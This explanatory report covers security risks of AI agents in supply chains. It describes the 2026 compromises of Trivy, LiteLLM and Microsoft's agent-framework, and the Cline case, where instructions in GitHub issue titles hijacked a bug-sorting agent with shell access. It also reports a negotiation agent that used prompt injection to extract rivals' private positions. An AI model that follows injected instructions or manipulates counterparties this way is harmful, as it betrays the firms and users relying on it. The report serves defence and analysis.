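# Security risks of AI agents in multi-tier supply chains

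## What AI agents do in a supply chain, and what they depend on

A supply chain is the network of companies that turns raw materials into a product and gets it to a customer. Companies now use AI agents to help run this network. These are programs built around a language model that can order stock, bargain with suppliers, book trucks or update software with little human help. An agent also has its own supply chain of code, a model, computing services and data, which come from other firms and from volunteers. The company using the agent deals directly with only a few of these suppliers. The security risks arise because the agent connects the two chains. An attack on an obscure piece of code can make an agent place a false order for steel, and a distant supplier's wrong figure can end up in an agent's instructions to a carrier.

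### Tiers of goods and tiers of software

People who manage supply chains count the distance between companies in tiers. A tier 1 supplier sells to the buyer, a tier 2 supplier sells to tier 1, and so on. The Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, is close to the simplest case. A retailer orders beer from a wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from a distributor, and the distributor orders from a factory. For the retailer, the wholesaler is tier 1, the distributor tier 2 and the factory tier 3. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the four human players with AI agents and kept the rules that make the game hard. The players normally cannot talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. The factory therefore has to estimate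 customer demand from the distributor's orders, and the retailer learns that the factory has stopped only when the wholesaler's deliveries fall short.

Software also has tiers, though its buyers often overlook them. A company that sells a program usually writes only part of it. The rest comes from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish for reuse, and many packages need further packages to run. If the program needs package A and A needs package B, then B is a transitive dependency, a component that is present only because another component needs it. Nobody at the company chose B, and nobody there may have heard of it. Many packages come free from volunteers, who have no contract with the companies that use their code and no list of those companies. New versions can also spread much faster than physical goods, because a program that accepts updates automatically can install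 one within minutes of its release.

### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that runs it in a loop, in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a paper funded by the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, such as a stock database or an email account. The paper does not count a system without the loop as an agent.

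In a program that reorders parts, one pass of the loop might begin with the model outputting a request for the stock level of a certain motor. The harness sends the request to the warehouse database and returns the answer, 90 units. The model calculates that 90 units will last nine days, then outputs a request for the supplier's current price. The harness can also impose an approval checkpoint at any point, which halts the loop until a person agrees.

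Reid and colleagues think current agents work best in software engineering, because a program can test the result and errors surface quickly. They see more trouble in long-range planning, where nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early mistakes compound with every later step. Buying stock seems closer to long-range planning, because weeks may pass before anyone knows whether an order was sensible.

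### Which jobs agents do now

Three kinds of system matter for supply chains. One is procurement and replenishment agents, which buy goods. The research firm Gartner (2025) gave the example of an agent that purchases supplies by itself based on stock levels, projected demand and market conditions. Products on the market do parts of that job. In November 2026 GrubMarket introduced an agent that prepares food distributors' purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before they create an order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders*. Smaller buyers can get agents in software they already rent. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) covers one such platform for mid-sized companies, which added three more agents in July. Among larger buyers,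 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that agree binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

Logistics agents arrange transport, and the best accounts of them come from a company that runs them. In January the freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) announced two agents that handle missed pickups in shared trucks, where one truck may carry freight from up to 20 shippers and one missed pickup disrupts the rest. One agent phones the carrier to find out what happened, and the other decides what to do next. Together they can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. The company said it had automated 95% of these checks, across more than 11,000 customers. It described a fleet of "30+" agents in January, but in March C.H. Robinson (2026) reported "hundreds of connected AI agents" for pricing, orders, appointments, freight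 matching, tracking and invoicing, with a coordinating program above them. That is a lot of growth for six weeks, so the company may have changed how it counts agents. Both announcements are publicity, and neither includes the number of decisions a person reviews. People would have little time to approve each decision beforehand when the agents make 100 at once.

Agents that write, install or publish software are also part of the supply chain because they maintain the programs that the buying and shipping agents run on. They also choose packages, which makes them buyers of a sort in the digital chain. About two in ten respondents to the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations were scaling up coding agents, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. That figure does not distinguish coding agents that only suggest changes from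 those that publish releases by themselves.

### How widely companies use them, and with how much freedom

Published adoption figures for supply-chain agents vary widely. ORO Labs, a procurement-software vendor, surveyed more than 200 procurement executives at companies with revenue above $500 million and found that 73% had begun deploying agents, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Procurement faces rising pressure* (2025). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a cross-industry survey that puts supply chain and inventory management at 5%, tied for lowest with legal work and corporate finance. Much of the gap arises because the surveys measured different groups and activities. The 73% counts any start on deployment among procurement executives, while the 5% is a share of respondents in all industries and covers inventory rather than purchasing. The Hackett Group, an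 advisory firm, found that 21% of companies use agents in live operation to pay suppliers' bills, the procurement task with the highest adoption, according to SAP's *Agentic AI helps automate work, cut costs in procurement*. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how widely agents handle real orders every day.

Larger organisations are also more likely to be scaling agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share doing so in at least one function rose in a year from 27% to 40% among organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, but stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. For comparison, the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that around 35% of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI of any kind in June 2026.

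BCG's *Scaling agentic AI in tech procurement* has the most useful evidence on how much freedom companies give AI agents to act. It draws on a 2026 survey of more than 200 technology and procurement leaders. The consultancy distinguishes agents that only recommend, agents that do the work but wait for a person to approve significant decisions, and agents that decide and act alone within set limits. A clear majority of companies keep a human in control. When asked about organisational barriers, 71% of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions and 66% named security and intellectual-property risks. The survey covered technology purchasing, so its findings may not apply exactly to buying motors and steel.

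Those limits tend to loosen over time. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent company Lio, described the usual path in an October 2026 interview, which 鲍 wrote up in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first the agent proposes each move in a negotiation and a person approves it. As customers gain confidence, they let it negotiate alone on purchases of a few thousand dollars, then tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. Lio keeps a human expert involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is selling these agents, but something else he said counts slightly against them: before agents, companies hardly bothered to negotiate purchases under $50,000 because they lacked the staff. Agents therefore first gain autonomy over the spending that people were watching least.

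Gartner expects autonomous planning to grow slowly, although 83% of organisations in its survey of 243 senior leaders had already spent at least $3 million on automating supply-chain planning. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that by 2030 only 5% of organisations automating their planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. Gartner expects companies to automate routine replenishment first and leave decisions about inventory policy and network layout to people. The forecast covers planning as a whole, so a company could fall well short of the one-tenth mark and still let an agent send out thousands of small orders.

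### A manufacturer and its two chains

Take an invented but ordinary case: a mid-sized manufacturer of industrial pumps that rents an ordering agent from a software vendor. The agent watches stock, reads suppliers' quotations and places orders. It may send orders below $10,000 by itself, and a human buyer approves anything larger. The manufacturer depends on these links:

| Distance from the manufacturer | Digital chain | Goods chain |
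|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The agent vendor, which sells the ordering agent | The motor maker, which sells electric motors; the freight carrier, which delivers them |
| Tier 2 | The model provider, which runs the language model; the AI gateway, which passes the vendor's requests to this and other model providers and holds the keys for all of them | The bearing maker, which supplies the motor maker |
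| Tier 3 | The cloud platform, which rents out the servers that the model provider and the gateway run on; the volunteer-run packages inside the gateway | The steel mill, which supplies the bearing maker |
| Beyond | Further packages that those packages need | The mine and the scrap dealers that supply the mill |

The columns simplify the supply chain. The agent vendor may well rent servers from the same cloud platform, which would then be in both tier 2 and tier 3, and the motor maker may have its own agent that uses the same model provider. The manufacturer has contracts only with tier 1 companies.

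When the agent orders 40 motors, the vendor's software collects the stock figures and the motor maker's latest quotation and sends them, with the vendor's standing instructions, to the gateway. The gateway attaches the right key and forwards everything to the model provider. The model's reply, a draft order, comes back by the same route, and the vendor's software enters it in the manufacturer's purchasing system. At several points a program has to show that it may act for somebody. It does this with a token, a digital credential that lets a program act for an account without a password. (The small units of text that a model reads are also called tokens, or, less ambiguously, "text tokens".) The vendor holds a token for the manufacturer's purchasing system, and the gateway's keys work the same way. Anyone who copies a token can generally do whatever its rightful holder can do, until it expires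 or somebody cancels it.

Parties the manufacturer never chose therefore hold a good deal of power. Inherited trust is the access or belief that a hidden component receives because something the buyer chose relies on it. The manufacturer chose the agent vendor but not the volunteer-run package inside the gateway, which runs with the gateway's permissions and may be able to read every key the gateway holds. The agent also treats the motor maker's delivery date as a fact, though the date may be no more reliable than a promise from the bearing maker. In SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, Deb Banerjee of the security company Anvilogic warns that vendors' agents need the kind of broad system access that companies used to reserve for trusted employees and closely checked accounts. Banerjee's firm sells monitoring, but an agent does need access to do its job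 and cannot, for example, place orders without being able to write to the purchasing system.

New code enters this arrangement through automated build and release pipelines, often called CI/CD. When a programmer at the agent vendor changes the code, the pipeline fetches the packages the program needs, builds a new version, tests it and sends it to customers. The pipeline needs its own tokens to publish. An intruder who controls it can add code to a release that reaches customers through the usual channel under the vendor's name.

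Attackers can also use prompt injection, which is text in something an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between them. A quotation from the motor maker could contain an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to accept any price. Something similar happened in a competition that researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins ran between negotiating agents. PYMNTS reported that people from over 40 countries entered agents, which took part in more than 180,000 negotiations, and that one of the high performers, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to trick its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. No real suppliers stood to lose money in the competition, but an agent on the other side of a real deal would have the same incentive.

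### Compromise and confident error

Two kinds of problem can spread along these links. The first is a compromise, which an attacker causes deliberately. An attacker might steal the password of the volunteer who maintains a package in the gateway, publish a version that copies keys, and wait for the gateway's pipeline to fetch it. An attacker might also hide an instruction in an invoice. The attacker usually wants money or data and has a reason to avoid detection.

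An AI agent can make a confident error without an attacker. For example, it might misread a delivery time of two weeks as twelve and order six times the motors it needs, and the order would look like any correct one. Reid and colleagues list weaknesses of language models that make such errors likely: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and often express too much or too little confidence. The fault can also begin outside the agent. In an opinion article, Banerjee imagines an agent receiving corrupted data from a port during a shortage and responding by cancelling freight routes or sending reserve stock to the wrong place. The scenario is hypothetical, but each step uses only permissions that a logistics agent would ordinarily have.

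An attack and an agent's miscalculation can look identical to the motor maker, because in both cases an order for far too many motors arrives from a customer's genuine account. The defences differ. Checking who published a package may expose a stolen release, and cancelling a token locks out a thief, but neither helps when a genuine agent running genuine code miscalculates an order. A cap on order size would limit the damage in both cases, even before anyone knew which had occurred.

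## Open-source packages beneath an agent

Programmers usually install packages with a package manager, a program that downloads them from a public registry and puts them where other software can find them. Much AI software uses Python, whose main registry, PyPI, gains some 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. Each package comes with a list of the other packages it needs. The package manager downloads those too, then the packages they need, and so on until nothing is missing, so one short command can install dozens of packages.

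The lists also specify which versions are acceptable. An entry can name one exact version, which programmers call pinning. More often it sets only a minimum, and the package manager installs the newest version that qualifies. Users get bug fixes automatically this way, but they also get malware if someone publishes it under a trusted name. In March 2026 attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, an AI gateway much like the one beneath the pump manufacturer's ordering agent. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, 2,337 packages on PyPI list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 1,388 set only a minimum version, and 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious releases. The count excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

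FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the AI company found the malware by accident. An engineer's laptop was running Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor started one of the company's own plugins, which used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools and data sources. The plugin needed LiteLLM, so the package manager fetched the newest version, which attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier, according to FutureSearch's timeline. The laptop then froze because a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself. Without the bug, the engineer might not have noticed the malware.

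### How much software sits underneath

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how much open-source software an AI system can depend on. They first listed the jobs involved in building and running such a system, from collecting training data to delivering a model's answers. They then used a language model to help find candidate open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version. The final list had 48 projects.

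They then used each project's own package manager to trace its dependencies. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages once indirect dependencies are included. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages underneath add another 309 million, nearly four times as many. Of the projects' own code, 51 million lines belong to general software that packages programs, runs them on servers and collects their logs, and has little to do with AI in particular.

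These figures describe a whole AI stack, including the software for training a model. A company that rents a finished model does not install the training software, so a single ordering agent probably depends on far fewer packages. In other ways the count is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++, and left out dependencies that a program loads only when it runs, such as drivers for graphics chips. A different choice of 48 projects would also give a different total, though any realistic choice would probably still give a large one.

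### The chance that at least one package is bad

A rough calculation shows why the number of packages matters. Suppose that attackers have a chance p of compromising any given package within a year, and that what happens to one package has no bearing on the others. Each package then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is therefore:

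1 − (1 − p)^n

If p = 0.0001, an invented figure that amounts to one compromise a year for every 10,000 packages, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 0.5% for the 48 projects, 37% for the 4,664 direct dependencies and 68% for the 11,508 packages. A company that considered only the 48 projects it had picked would see a remote risk, even though a compromise somewhere among the 11,508 packages is more likely than not.

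The formula relies on two false assumptions, one of which is that packages are compromised independently. Packages share maintainers, build tools and publishing accounts, so they tend to be compromised together. If the average risk per package stays the same, this clustering means that the formula overstates the chance of any compromise in a given year and understates how many packages are affected in a year when one occurs. Suppose the 11,508 packages fell into about 115 groups of 100, each with one publishing account, and that each account had the same yearly risk of 0.0001. The chance of at least one compromise would drop from 68% to about 1.1%, but a single stolen password would compromise 100 packages. The expected number of compromised packages would stay at a little over one a year. However, when a theft from one package gives attackers the password for the next, the average risk rises.

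The other false assumption is that every package carries the same risk. If the same total risk is spread unevenly, the formula's result is slightly too low. For example, if 100 of the packages had a 1% chance each and the rest shared what was left of the total, the answer would move from 68.4% to 68.5%. The choice of p is a much bigger source of error. PyPI notes that attackers in this kind of campaign insert malware into packages that many people already use. The projects in an AI stack tend to be popular, so a registry-wide average would be too low for them, and the formula would understate the risk.

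Even a correct figure would give only the chance that attackers poison something in the stack during the year. The malware reaches a particular company only if it installs the bad version before someone removes that version. In March 2026, removal usually took a few hours.

### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

The March attacks began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many programmers run it automatically in their build and release pipelines. Those pipelines hold tokens for publishing software and using cloud servers, so anyone who controls the scanner may be able to access the tokens.

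In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and took a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials (passwords, tokens and keys), but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with one working token could have copied the new credentials.

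On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered two add-ons that install and run Trivy in pipelines on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A pipeline often calls such an add-on by a tag, a label that points to one version of the code. Whoever controls the project can move the tag to different code, and every pipeline that uses the tag will run that code next time. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one add-on and all seven on the other. Their malware ran first and the genuine scan followed, so the pipelines appeared to finish normally. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua Security considers it plausible that the group was responsible but has not ruled out that someone else used its name.

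Checkmarx, another security company, came next, on 23 March. Its free scanner KICS checks the files that programmers use to set up servers. Checkmarx (2026) reported malicious code in the GitHub add-ons for KICS and another of its scanning tools, and in two plugins for code editors. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* counted 35 hijacked tags on the KICS add-on. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reported that all 91 tags on the other add-on were hijacked, more than early accounts suggested.

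In April, Checkmarx's *Supply Chain Security Incident Update* (2026) identified the Trivy attack as the likely source of the credentials, and a later Checkmarx timeline (2026) said so without qualification. After the first clean-up, the intruders copied data from the company's code repositories on 30 March and published a second wave of malicious releases on 22 April, using credentials that had remained in a cache.

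LiteLLM was compromised on 24 March. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the compromise to the pipeline that tested and released their software. The pipeline ran Trivy as a safety check without pinning its version. All the steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived tokens for publishing on PyPI and elsewhere, so the poisoned Trivy could read tokens that a scanner does not need. The attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. FutureSearch, citing the security company Snyk, blamed Checkmarx's scanner instead, but both LiteLLM and PyPI name Trivy.

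A count of dependencies would probably have missed this link, because Trivy was a tool in LiteLLM's pipeline and not part of the product. Cesarano and Monperrus counted what package managers can resolve. They describe the attack as one in which a compromised pipeline builds malware into a release and signs it as genuine, but the evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. The public code repository had no matching release, so anyone who compared it with PyPI could have noticed.

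Both versions contained code to collect passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and send them to the attackers. If the gateway in the pump manufacturer's chain had installed 1.82.8, the attackers could have taken its keys for every model provider. They could also have taken the token for the manufacturer's purchasing system if the agent vendor kept it on the same machine. Companies that used LiteLLM's official server image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies.

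Three days later, on 27 March, attackers published two malicious versions of the Python package from Telnyx, a voice and messaging company. They used stolen PyPI credentials and bypassed the normal release process, according to GitLab's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026). The origin of those credentials is less certain. PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and the Telnyx releases to a token that leaked through Trivy. BeyondMachines reported that researchers at Endor Labs think the Telnyx token most likely came from the LiteLLM theft. Telnyx (2026) was still investigating when it published its notice.

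The link from Trivy to LiteLLM has much better support, but it also has gaps. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) points out that nobody has published the record of the pipeline run that exposed the token, or a PyPI login record that ties the upload to that token. LiteLLM first said that the incident "may be linked" to Trivy, and later called this its present understanding.

The periods during which the malicious versions were available, mostly from the maintainers' notices, were as follows:

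| Component | Available from (UTC) | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy's two GitHub add-ons | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours and about 4 hours |
| Trivy server images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| Checkmarx's two editor plugins | 23 March, 02:53 | About 13 hours |
| Checkmarx's two GitHub add-ons | 23 March, 12:58 | About 4 hours |
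| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | About 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 27 March, 03:51 | 3 hours 42 minutes (PyPI) or up to 6 hours 22 minutes (Telnyx) |

PyPI runs the registry and carried out both quarantines, so its figures are probably the ones to use where the accounts differ.

### Downloads, exposed companies and confirmed victims

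PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions over 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. The malicious versions were therefore downloaded at about 46% of the normal rate, or 39% to 53% across the weekly range, which gives a rough idea of how many users install the newest version. PyPI concluded that between 40% and 50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version.

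The estimate assumes that Tuesday traffic matches the weekly average. Weekdays are probably busier than weekends, which would make the true share somewhat lower. However, FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, which would be about 60% of normal traffic and suggests a higher share. Either way, a large share of installations accepted new code within hours of its release, before anyone had much chance to examine it. A waiting period before installing new versions would have protected most of them.

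Download counts can overstate the number of victims. An automated pipeline may download a fresh copy every time it runs, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. The malware in 1.82.7 also ran only in programs that loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM, whereas the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. But download counts can also understate the number of affected machines, since a programmer can download a package once, build it into a server image and run that image on many machines.

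Far fewer victims have been confirmed. One is Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and the size of the breach is unconfirmed.

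The European Commission was another victim, through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the intruders got in through the poisoned scanner. They obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March, the day the malicious version of Trivy appeared. About 340 gigabytes of stolen data, including names and email addresses, later appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*, reported that the breach exposed data from at least 30 EU bodies. Most of those bodies had presumably made no decision about Trivy.

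In August CloudSEK, which sells threat intelligence, published a far larger figure of more than 2,500 potentially exposed organisations. It warned against reading this as a count of victims. The figure came from a collection of material that the attackers had apparently captured, and an organisation's appearance there does not establish that anyone used its secrets. CloudSEK found secrets in the records of 31 organisations in a sample of 35, but it had selected the sample for high confidence, so the same proportion may not hold for the rest.

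CloudSEK's figure of 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines looks like a mislabelled count of files. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) describes the dataset as roughly 434,000 captured files. Another security company, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files in an archive of the stolen material, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Only 118,829 of these files were records from pipeline machines, relating to 2,488 business domains, and one busy pipeline could have produced many of them.

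### Microsoft's agent-framework

Attackers have since targeted packages made specifically for building agents. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework on PyPI, less than a month after *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reported a second compromise of LiteLLM. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used agent-framework. It looked mainly for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for build pipelines. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) lists the same targets.

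This attack was much smaller than the one on LiteLLM. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 220 every 55 minutes, including safe versions. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free public web service that accepts at most 100 messages per address, and Read confirmed that it had received no more than 50. Each message could still contain working credentials for a company's cloud account or release pipeline, which could give the attackers a way into another package.

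On the day of the attack, Wiz had not confirmed how the attackers got in. Microsoft's public repository contained neither the malicious code nor a release numbered 1.26.1. Genuine releases come in two file formats with a matching version of a companion package, but 1.26.1 came in one format and still relied on the old companion version. This suggests that someone built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, as happened with LiteLLM in March. A stolen PyPI token would explain that. Attackers had used one earlier in the year to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Wiz had not linked the two incidents.

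## Agents that build, install and publish software

Software companies use AI agents to sort bug reports, write code changes, choose packages and run the commands that install them. These jobs usually bring the agent close to the build and release pipeline, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gains whatever access it has. The pump manufacturer therefore also depends on any agents that its agent vendor uses to write software.

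Malicious or unauthorised releases of Cline and LiteLLM went out in 2026 after attackers obtained credentials that an agent, or the system running it, had exposed. Both companies have published detailed accounts.

### Cline's bug-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers use in a code editor or from the command line. Its code is on GitHub, where users can open "issues", which are public bug reports or requests. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers set up an AI agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude, to read and answer new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger this agent by opening an issue. The agent also had shell access, meaning it could run any command on the machine it was using.

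The title of each issue went straight into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could write an instruction as a title and have the agent follow it. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this in late December and tested it on a copy of Cline's repository. He reported in *Clinejection* (2026) that the agent followed the instruction in every attempt.

Cline had let its bug-sorting agent read the code but not change it, and had given it no publishing tokens. However, the agent shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files from earlier runs to save time on later ones, and GitHub lets every automated job on a project's main branch write to the same cache. Someone who controlled the agent could force the genuine files out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. The nightly job, which held publishing tokens, would then load and run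 the altered files.

Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Khan pointed out that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor plugin tie a token to the publisher rather than to one plugin. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for its nightly and ordinary command-line releases.

Khan reported these findings to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried three more times in January and February but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

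Cline also began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all of them.

On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The editor plugin, which has had more than five million installs, was safe because Cline had properly replaced the tokens used to publish it. Somebody with the npm token could also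 have published a program that stole passwords, but the official advisory rates the incident as low severity, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

It is less certain how the thief got the token. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of cache tampering. Khan called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not tell whether the thief had used it. Snyk treats it as settled that the thief did. Khan tested the first step of the path from the agent to the tokens and Cline confirmed the others, so the path was usable, and the thief probably took it.

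### LiteLLM's agent platform

The second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, involved agents less directly. The company had an experimental platform on which coding agents could write changes to its software and submit them for approval as pull requests. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), written by the company's director of security and one of its engineers, traces the attack back to 27 May, when a configuration file containing the platform's master key went into a public repository. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

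The platform needed permission to submit pull requests on GitHub. A separate account with narrow rights would have been enough, but LiteLLM had instead given the platform an unrestricted token from the organisation owner's account. On 10 October, four and a half months after the leak, an attacker entered the platform with the master key and copied the owner's token. This gave the attacker full control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub treats a token of this type as having already passed two-factor login, so it did not require further proof of identity before sensitive changes.

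The attacker used this access to run jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline build LiteLLM from a repository the attacker controlled. An ordinary pull request failed because very few people could approve changes to the pipeline, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

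Normally a release also needed approval from an account that was locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

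The official pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Staff found out shortly before 13:00. The version was no longer available on PyPI by 13:23, and the matching server images were gone by 14:20. The attackers had bypassed the pipeline in March, but the October release came through it and carried a genuine signature.

The later account by Jensen and Wang suggests that one token could switch off LiteLLM's other security controls, so they were not independent of it. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM had written that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls".

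The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). That is about 480 a minute over the 103 minutes on PyPI, compared with about 780 a minute at a similar time of day in March. The rate may be lower because more users have pinned their versions since March, but LiteLLM's normal traffic may also have changed, and Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently.

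Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could run. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the owner's expense.

No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, five days after the release. Companies can take much longer than that to discover a theft, so the lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence of how many there were. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

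LiteLLM has since cancelled tokens across its internal systems and changed how it signs releases. On 15 November it stopped using a stored signing key, so there is no longer one to steal. This change alone would not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker had the pipeline do the signing.

### Old techniques and new combinations

Cline says that prompt injection, cache tampering and credential theft "aren't new, but the combination is". Khan agrees that the parts are old and thinks the danger lies in how easily an attacker can get in through an agent. Previously, to reach a release pipeline, an outsider had to get code into the project, take over a maintainer's account or find an automated job that ran strangers' code. In the Cline attack, writing an issue title was enough. Snyk compares the case with an attack on the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, which had the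 same structure but started with code instead of ordinary language.

Others blame such incidents on poor credential hygiene, meaning a failure to keep powerful tokens off exposed systems, to cancel leaked tokens and to check that the cancellation worked. Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance, stressed that the October attack on LiteLLM "involved no model at all" (Neely, 2026, *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*). Attackers have also hijacked release pipelines this year without an agent's help. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a case from May in which the attacker reached a release job through a poisoned cache, much as in the Cline case. The attacker got in through a job that ran outsiders' code with too much access, a mistake security researchers have documented since 2021. In June, someone used a stolen maintainer account to publish more than 30 malicious npm packages under Red Hat's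 name, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026).

The LiteLLM case mostly supports the hygiene view. No agent misread anything or followed a hostile instruction, and the company would have prevented the attack by cancelling a key it had already marked for cancellation. The agents matter because they were the reason the platform held a GitHub token, but an owner's token would have been just as dangerous in any other internal tool.

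Poor credential handling explains only part of the Cline case. Deleting the right token would have stopped the release of 17 February, but a stranger with a free GitHub account could reach that token because an agent with shell access was reading text written by strangers. Cline now considers this equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access. Few maintainers would do that knowingly, but in the configuration file it looked like a bot that answers bug reports. Giving strangers shell access is an old mistake, and what is probably new is that it is harder to recognise.

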